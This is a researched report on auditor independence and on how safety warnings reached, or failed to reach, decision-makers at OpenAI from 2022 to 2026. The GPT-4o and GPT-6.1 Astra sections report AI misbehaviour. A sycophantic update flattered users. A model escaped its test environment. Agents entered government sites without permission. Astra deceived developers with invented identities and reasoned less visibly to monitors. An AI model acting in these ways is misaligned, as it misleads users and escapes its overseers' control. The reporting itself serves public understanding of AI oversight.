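| Repeat checks | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

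Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Late in the second year, the researchers also sent these staff to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there.

At those plants, auditors reported 7% of readings for particles in smoke as above the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

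The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. The researchers also doubt that the parts would work alone. Without checks, auditors can take a higher fee and still report inaccurately, and those who need the plant's business next year still gain from a reputation for leniency.

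### When honest reports reduced pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of lower water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Pollution could fall without more plants obeying the law because the dirtiest ones were so far over the limit. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams, which would leave an average plant at almost five times the limit.

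The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a much stronger reason to clean up than moderate polluters, who had very little.

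The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. Even so, the finding that auditors became more honest is more certain than the size of the effect on pollution.

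A related experiment shows that collecting more information does not always help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled how often the regulator's own inspectors visited randomly chosen plants. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was already inspecting the plants it expected to be dirtiest, some up to ten times a year, so the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters. The researchers estimate that an inspection assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

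Running twice as many safety tests may change little at an AI developer if the extra results mostly concern faults that nobody would delay a launch for.

### What bad news costs an auditor

Gujarat's auditors worked in a market with low fees and poor supervision, and large accounting firms have more reputation to lose. But accountants who deliver bad news also seem to suffer for it. American auditors have to judge whether a listed company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate, are working, and they issue an adverse opinion if they find a serious weakness.

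Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that audit firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse internal control opinion in the previous year. The consequences were greatest when the client was important and when the opinion was likely to be more subjective, according to Thomson Reuters' *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners*. Bakke and colleagues do not think these partners had done worse audits. An evaluator who judges an AI model dangerous would likewise be giving a highly subjective opinion to a major client.

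Other companies seem to avoid strict auditors too. In *Don't make me look bad* (2019), Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied 885 local offices of American audit firms over 13 years. After an office reported a serious weakness at any client, its fees grew about 8% less in the following year, not counting the fees lost when the criticised clients left, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* describes a smaller effect, with client lists growing 2.8% more slowly. These are correlations, and an office that finds many weaknesses may be losing business for other reasons, but both studies found slower growth.

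Carbon offsets are a recent case where many auditors missed the same kind of problem. Companies buy offsets to compensate for their own emissions, and an auditor confirms that each project reduces emissions. Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese looked at 95 projects that other researchers had already accused of exaggerating their reductions. Auditors had approved them all, and about two-thirds of the auditors had missed the flaws, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Because Giles and Coglianese chose projects that were already suspect, the study can't show how often auditors fail, but it does suggest that the problem went beyond a few careless firms. They conclude that auditors can't vouch for offsets when the companies they inspect select and pay them, according to Energy Connects' *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon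 Offsets* (2025).

### Section 10A and the duty to tell the regulator

American law lets companies choose their auditors but sometimes requires an auditor's bad news to be reported outside the company. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, sets out the steps for escalating such news at listed companies (U.S. Code, *§ 78j–1*).

An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act must first determine whether one probably occurred. If so, the auditor must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. The company then has a chance to correct the problem.

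The auditor must report to the full board if the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and their failure to act is serious enough that the auditor expects to qualify its opinion or resign. If the auditor reports to the board on a Monday, the board has until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns.

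Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against an auditor over the contents of its report to the SEC, and the SEC can fine an auditor who wilfully fails to send one. The whistleblower laws also protect employees who report, and may reward them, but don't penalize employees who stay silent.

Auditors and boards rarely used the rule in its early years. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), by GAO, the office that audits government agencies for Congress, counted six reports up to December 1999. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) put the total at only 29 by May 2003. At that time, the SEC handled about 600 enforcement cases in a single year, roughly 140 of them involving accounting or auditing. John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the count, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats.

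The accounting profession explained the small number of reports to the SEC by saying that boards usually fix a problem once an auditor raises it. This is plausible, because a director who knows that the auditor must otherwise go to the SEC has a strong reason to act. But reports would also be rare if auditors avoided concluding that anything illegal had happened, and private conversations between auditors and boards leave no public record that could settle the matter. By 2003 the SEC had taken action against auditors in seven cases for failing to report, so at least some reports were probably missing for reasons other than boards fixing the problem.

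The SEC took the few reports it received seriously. Of the 29 companies reported, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003 and ten were under active investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had corrected the problem. Ordinary tips to the SEC lead to a visible result far less often. An auditor's report is hard to dismiss because the auditor has seen the books and is about to lose a client by reporting.

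### Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in two Philippine banks, did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts without reservation for more than a decade, according to PYMNTS's *Ernst & Young Faces Backlash Over Whistleblower Report On Wirecard*.

In 2016 an EY employee reported that senior managers at Wirecard might have committed fraud and that one had tried to bribe an auditor (Going Concern, *Wirecard Drama of the Day*). EY's anti-fraud team investigated, but a KPMG review later found that EY had ended the inquiry too early and left key questions open (The Irish Times, *Whistleblower warned EY of Wirecard fraud four years before collapse*). In 2018 an anti-fraud team at EY again warned of possible accounting manipulation, but within weeks the audit team decided not to look further,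 and it then approved the accounts (The Irish Times, *EY fraud unit found 'red-flag indicators' at Wirecard in 2018*).

Short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also publicly questioned Wirecard's Indian acquisitions in 2018. Insiders at its Singapore office raised concerns about suspicious transfers, which led to an internal investigation that March. The Financial Times reported that senior executives obstructed the investigation and forced whistleblowers out, according to *Stocks And Shares*, an account by the law firm Leigh Day.

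Between 2016 and 2018, EY also did not ask a Singapore bank whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the company and a trustee, according to City AM's *EY employee warned of Wirecard fraud four years before German firm’s collapse*. A senior auditor at a rival firm, quoted by Fortune (2020), said confirming bank balances was "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, but by then most of the damage was done.

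One case can't show that the fees influenced EY's judgement, since carelessness would look much the same. A rule like Section 10A might not have helped. It would have obliged EY to find out whether the 2016 allegations were probably true, and EY did open an inquiry. But the duty to go to the regulator begins only when the auditor concludes that something illegal probably happened, so an auditor who stops investigating before then has no duty to report. Someone repeating a sample of EY's checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, would have had a good chance of noticing that nobody had contacted the bank.

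### Choosing, paying and checking the auditor

The evidence from Gujarat supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company under audit. American law does this only in part, because the company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires and oversees the auditor. That keeps the finance chief from picking a friendly firm, but the directors may not want bad news either. Forcing auditors to rotate looks weaker. Gujarat's old system already had a three-year limit, and five different EY partners signed Wirecard's accounts in five years, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. Rotation also loses what an auditor has learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year because they need time to learn a client's books. Researchers have proposed independence terms for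 evaluators at AI developers, who would also need time to learn a developer's systems.

Auditors' pay should not depend on what they find, and it has to cover the cost of doing the work properly. The companies could still provide the money, as long as it goes through a pool and someone else sets the fee. Such a system need not be expensive. Duflo and colleagues estimated that theirs cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of $7,300 per plant, though they call these figures tentative.

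A check is easiest to repeat when a second person can measure the same thing. A second evaluator could rerun the first one's tests and compare scores if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But if the second evaluator disagreed about whether those scores make a launch too dangerous, no measurement would settle the question.

The auditor's findings also have to reach someone who can penalize the company for ignoring them. In Gujarat that was a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, and under Section 10A it is the SEC. But Section 10A covers only illegal acts, so an AI version would not cover a dangerous model that breaks no law. Lawmakers would have to choose another trigger, such as a test result above a limit the developer published in advance.

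## Launch decisions and the board at OpenAI, 2022 to 2026

No American agency licenses AI models, so anyone who raises a safety warning inside OpenAI has to persuade its staff or board to act. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose founding documents made benefiting humanity a legal duty, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had an unusually clear right to put safety ahead of revenue, but the directors could use it only if they knew what the company was about to release.

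### The GPT-4 test in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up the procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's release. Microsoft lists GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, among the models that went through this review.

In 2022, however, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users did not know they were part of it, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft's statement and the New Yorker's account can both be true if the joint board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test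 and before the public launch.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee asked Tasha McCauley as she was leaving a board meeting whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to passages of the investigation that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, recalled that the lapse was "kind of completely ignored".

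If OpenAI did advise against the test, Microsoft was mainly to blame for it. Altman's silence is a separate problem, because the directors could not insist that Microsoft respect the review if they didn't know Microsoft had skipped it.

Late in 2022, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved several features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. A director who relied on the briefing alone would have believed that the review was complete.

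### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Toner gave her fullest public account in May 2024, after she had left the board. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She also said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" and had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund (a second Fortune article, 2024). When the directors raised a concern, she said, he always had an explanation that sounded harmless.

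Toner, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati began documenting Altman's conduct. Sutskever assembled about seventy pages of internal messages. On 16 November 2023 the board voted to dismiss Altman and make Murati interim chief executive. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave almost no details.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. At one meeting, executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Nearly all employees then threatened to leave, including Murati and Sutskever, who had helped build the case against Altman. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

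Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. The directors were not trying to prevent a launch, although people often describe the episode as a safety board trying to stop a reckless company. However, some of the statements the directors had stopped trusting were about safety approvals, so trust and safety are hard to separate in this case.

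OpenAI rejects Toner's version. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The two directors who oversaw the review said it had found no safety concern that made it necessary to replace Altman. A review of that size deserves more weight than a company's ordinary denial. However, the firm produced no written report for the public, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers examined the false safety approvals that Toner described. According to The New Yorker, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the results, but a person with direct knowledge called this a lie.

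OpenAI's directors had more formal power than any risk officer at a bank, but they could not sustain their decision to dismiss the chief executive. The dismissal put every employee's job and shares in doubt, and the directors had not given staff a reason to accept that. Holding back one model would threaten employees far less, so a board might find that power easier to use.

### The advisory group and the board committee

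In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than ten days after dissolving the team, the company announced a Safety and Security Committee, as Morris (2024) reports in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. Four directors, including Altman, led it, and the other members were OpenAI executives and technical leaders, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives*. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

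In September 2024, Sam Altman and the other executives left OpenAI's safety committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were the directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

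| | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | OpenAI staff | Altman and other executives | Directors who are not executives |
| Main source of information | Test results from OpenAI's teams | The advisory group | Briefings by leadership, contact with safety staff |
| Power over a launch | Recommends safeguards | Decides | Can delay it or reverse the decision |

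A finding normally goes to the Safety Advisory Group first. In April 2025 its chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, and a company spokesperson said the group's leaders would rotate after one year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in fresh views, but whoever tells an executive to delay a product will soon need another job in the same company. HBOS's risk directors were in a similar position. OpenAI's published framework did not name the group's members.

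The committee of directors still relies on company leadership to brief it on major releases, which was the weak point in 2022. Regular contact with the safety teams lets it check what executives say, as Toner did when she asked for documents. But those teams have changed repeatedly. OpenAI replaced the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2024, and the successor stepped down in 2025. By then the company had divided the work among several teams. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which the company disputes.

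OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a more conventional profit-making company. In October 2025 the attorneys general obtained a commitment that decisions about safety and security would come before financial considerations. Kolter, who leads OpenAI's safety committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. The agreement lets him attend every company board meeting as an observer and see the safety information its directors receive, as O'Brien (2025) explains in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The committee's three other members at the time also sat on the company's board, so they were responsible for the business whose launches they might have to delay.

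Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He described one of these powers as the ability to "request delays" until certain safeguards are in place, which sounds weaker than the authority to impose them. The difference may only be polite wording, since OpenAI would find it awkward to refuse after promising two attorneys general to put safety first.

No delay or refusal by the committee is publicly known. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may have forced changes that nobody outside heard about, never needed to, or approved everything it saw. It could reasonably keep unreleased products secret and still publish the number of delays each year without naming models. Employees would then have some idea whether taking a concern to the committee is worth the risk. Three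 safety researchers did write to both the committee and the advisory group, but only after OpenAI dismissed them in autumn 2026.

Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the commitments could matter a great deal or remain "words on paper". He was cautiously optimistic, especially if the committee could hire its own staff.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the committee in September 2026 and warned publicly that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put his rough personal estimate of that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Given those beliefs, he is unlikely to approve a launch just to avoid conflict. He can still be outvoted, and he asked the public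 to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The model encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is the most detailed public account of one of the company's launch decisions.

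The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like agreement, so this probably taught the model to agree. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

Before launching an update, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked for safety problems, and then gave the model to a small group of users. The automatic tests looked good and the users seemed to like the update, but some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

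OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse. The decision-makers therefore had only a vague unease to weigh against favourable numbers, and they approved the launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

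The finding had reached the people with authority over the release, but they did not give it enough weight. In the decision-makers' defence, no tester had explicitly reported sycophancy, though some had worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If they felt uneasy about every update, launching despite their doubts was more reasonable than it looks now.

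The stronger criticism is that the user trial could not reveal the model's flattery and may even have rewarded it, because a model that flatters people will score well when they are asked how much they like it. The favourable result should therefore have counted for little against testers who had noticed something odd about the model's manner. Delaying the update would also have done little harm, because it was routine and the previous version worked.

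The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Merck took years to withdraw Vioxx after the first sign of heart risk, partly because it kept disputing what the evidence meant. OpenAI could not dispute the evidence as easily once users could see the flattery.

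OpenAI then promised to treat personality, deception, hallucination and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' judgement or indirect measurements could be enough to block one, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned to test for sycophancy and, for some updates, to run an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

The new rule makes it harder to dismiss a tester's concern just because no score supports it. However, it doesn't give testers a veto or set how many of them must be uneasy to block a launch, so someone still has to judge whether their concerns are serious enough. OpenAI's account does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the committee of directors. The committee receives briefings on major releases, so an update that the company expected to be "fairly subtle" probably never reached it.

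### Adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the plan drew immediate criticism and that Altman defended it publicly. Anyone inside the company who wanted to stop "adult mode" now had to persuade the chief executive to reverse himself publicly.

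Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan and raised concerns about child safety. Outside experts OpenAI had appointed to advise on users' well-being also objected, according to The Wall Street Journal. Neither Beiermeister nor the advisers are known to have had the power to stop the launch.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026. She had been on a leave of absence beforehand, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The company's stated reason was a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, which she denies.

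The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The complaint and the company's investigation of it are private. The timing is suspicious, but an employee who objects to a product can also be the subject of a genuine complaint, and a company can hardly ignore a complaint because of her views on a launch. Sarbanes-Oxley would not protect her, because her objections did not concern fraud at a listed company.

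OpenAI postponed adult mode and, in March 2026, shelved it indefinitely, according to the Financial Times. The objectors got the result they wanted, at least for a time, but it isn't clear that they caused it, because the company had commercial reasons to concentrate on other products. Beiermeister had lost her job about two months earlier, so her former colleagues may well conclude that being right would not have protected them.

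### Tumbler Ridge

Developers also make deployment decisions about individual users. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI flagged the account, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the authorities.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school, and then herself, according to DW.

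Accounts differ on who decided in 2025 not to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) writes that the group of employees decided against a report. Both rely on The Wall Street Journal. If managers overruled their staff, they received a warning and did not act on it, but if the employees made the decision themselves, they applied a rule that turned out to be too strict.

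The rule required an "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI said the conversations did not appear to meet it. According to Seekyoursounds, the company also said that reporting too many people causes harm, for example when police arrive at the home of someone who was never dangerous. ChatGPT's size makes this a real difficulty. If one in a million of its 500 million weekly users had written something that alarmed the staff, they would have had 500 cases a week, nearly all involving people who would never have hurt anyone.

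OpenAI had more choices than calling the police or doing nothing further. Once it had banned the account, it could no longer see whether the user's plans were becoming more specific on that account, so waiting for an imminent threat made less sense. The ban protected the company's product from misuse but did little to protect people in Tumbler Ridge. Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the shooting, but it would have given them about eight months to investigate.

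The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The government of British Columbia says that OpenAI's representatives met provincial officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged before the attack, and did not mention the account. They asked for a police contact the following day. The representatives may not have known about the account, which would mean that the finding had not been shared widely within the company.

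By 26 February, OpenAI had said that under its revised rules it would have reported the conversations to the police, and had promised the Canadian government further steps (*OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). In April, Altman apologised to the town. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

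### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, after its researchers had raised concerns, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Astra persisted longer with difficult tasks, which makes a model more useful, but it also did things that nobody had authorised. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

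This is the clearest public case of an internal finding that stopped a launch at OpenAI. The company gave up a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference, and some customers said they would move to Anthropic. Cynics suspected a publicity stunt, because calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive. Jackson replies that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so the announcement would have been an expensive way to attract attention.

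The researchers had test results, unlike the people who felt uneasy about GPT-4o. They also raised their concerns at a time when ignoring them would have been unusually risky, and the same test scores might have led to a different decision a year earlier. OpenAI had paused its most advanced training in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It paused again in September, after its agents entered government websites without permission (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day.

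Neither the Associated Press nor Jackson mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which may have demanded the delay, approved it, or only heard about it. The delay therefore cannot be counted as evidence that the committee's power works, even though this is the one model OpenAI is known to have withheld at the last moment.

OpenAI said it would keep using the same underlying model to build later versions of GPT-6, so the announcement did more to delay the technology than to end it. Not selling a model also does little to reduce the risks of running it inside the company, where the summer's escape had happened. The previous version was already public. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It had invented identities to deceive software developers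 and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. A company that withholds a model loses customers to any competitor that doesn't, and the competitors furthest behind have the most to gain from releasing theirs. He wants governments to assess models before release, which would keep a cautious developer from bearing that loss alone.

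## The dismissal of OpenAI safety researchers

Three days after OpenAI announced that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three people from its safety staff. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three deny this and say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

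A dispute like this could arise at any frontier developer, because most of what an employee could report about an unreleased model is confidential. Suppose a tester thinks a new training method makes a model harder to monitor. To get a second opinion from an outside expert, the tester has to describe the method, and that description would also be useful to a competitor. Developers need confidentiality rules, but those rules also give them a respectable reason to dismiss an employee whose concerns they find inconvenient.

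### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or main research secrets. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent the memo to some board members. By his own account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, the company's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

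OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He had shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers. He says that he had removed sensitive details first, that colleagues often shared such documents, and that the company objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him that it dismissed him rather than warning him again because of a memo he had written about security. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

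Both accounts could be partly true. Sharing the document may have broken a rule, and the memo may have determined how severe the penalty was. Only the two sides know what was said when OpenAI gave its reasons. If Aschenbrenner's account of the first warning is accurate, an employee was able to take a security finding to OpenAI's directors but was warned for doing so.

### Non-disparagement agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

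Daniel Kokotajlo left the same month and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Such agreements can cover even true information that is already public. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees who refused to sign one within 60 days could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo estimated that the shares he risked losing made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

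Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew. Within days OpenAI had promised not to take anyone's shares and had released most former employees from the agreements. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators told OpenAI that the public had to be able to trust its employment practices as well as its safety testing.

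After OpenAI's retreat, former employees could criticise the company but still could not reveal confidential information, which is what it accused Aschenbrenner of doing.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind addressed this problem in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat reported that they asked developers to accept four principles. Companies would stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and support open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. The fourth and most contentious principle was that companies should not punish employees who publish confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

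Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories accused their employers of recklessness but offered few details. The criticism is fair, since readers could not judge the danger without more details. The signatories could reply that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more, but the public still had to take their word for it.

### The leak inquiry

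On 1 September 2026, The Information reported on a technique behind Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of bad intentions. Astra's design reportedly improves its performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly blamed "confused reporting" for the alarm that followed. The Next Web (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had co-written a position paper in July 2025 that called the ability to monitor a model's reasoning new and fragile. Its authors included Pachocki and researchers from Redwood Research, a safety organisation where Ryan Greenblatt then worked. OpenAI describes the difficulty of monitoring Astra's reasoning as an open research priority. The safety concern was therefore already partly public, but the design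 details were a commercially valuable secret.

OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of passing details of its model designs to Greenblatt. In September the company's security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

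OpenAI had other reasons to be worried about keeping its secrets. A few weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

News of the dismissals came out on 1 October. OpenAI said then that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

### What each side says

On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, lists the recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They asked OpenAI to keep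 its models monitorable and to honour its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that they feared the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

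The researchers describe three different reasons for their dismissal.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it |
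| Mikita Balesni | Work with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He had removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally. OpenAI has not published its own account, so the table shows only one side. A pattern of misconduct could include all three or none of them.

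OpenAI still has not disclosed the crucial facts: what information the researchers shared, who received it and which written rule they broke. The company may have good reasons, because describing a leaked secret would disclose it again, and employers rarely discuss former employees' misconduct in public. The researchers say they kept the rules, but they might break them by publishing what they sent to outsiders to show that it was harmless.

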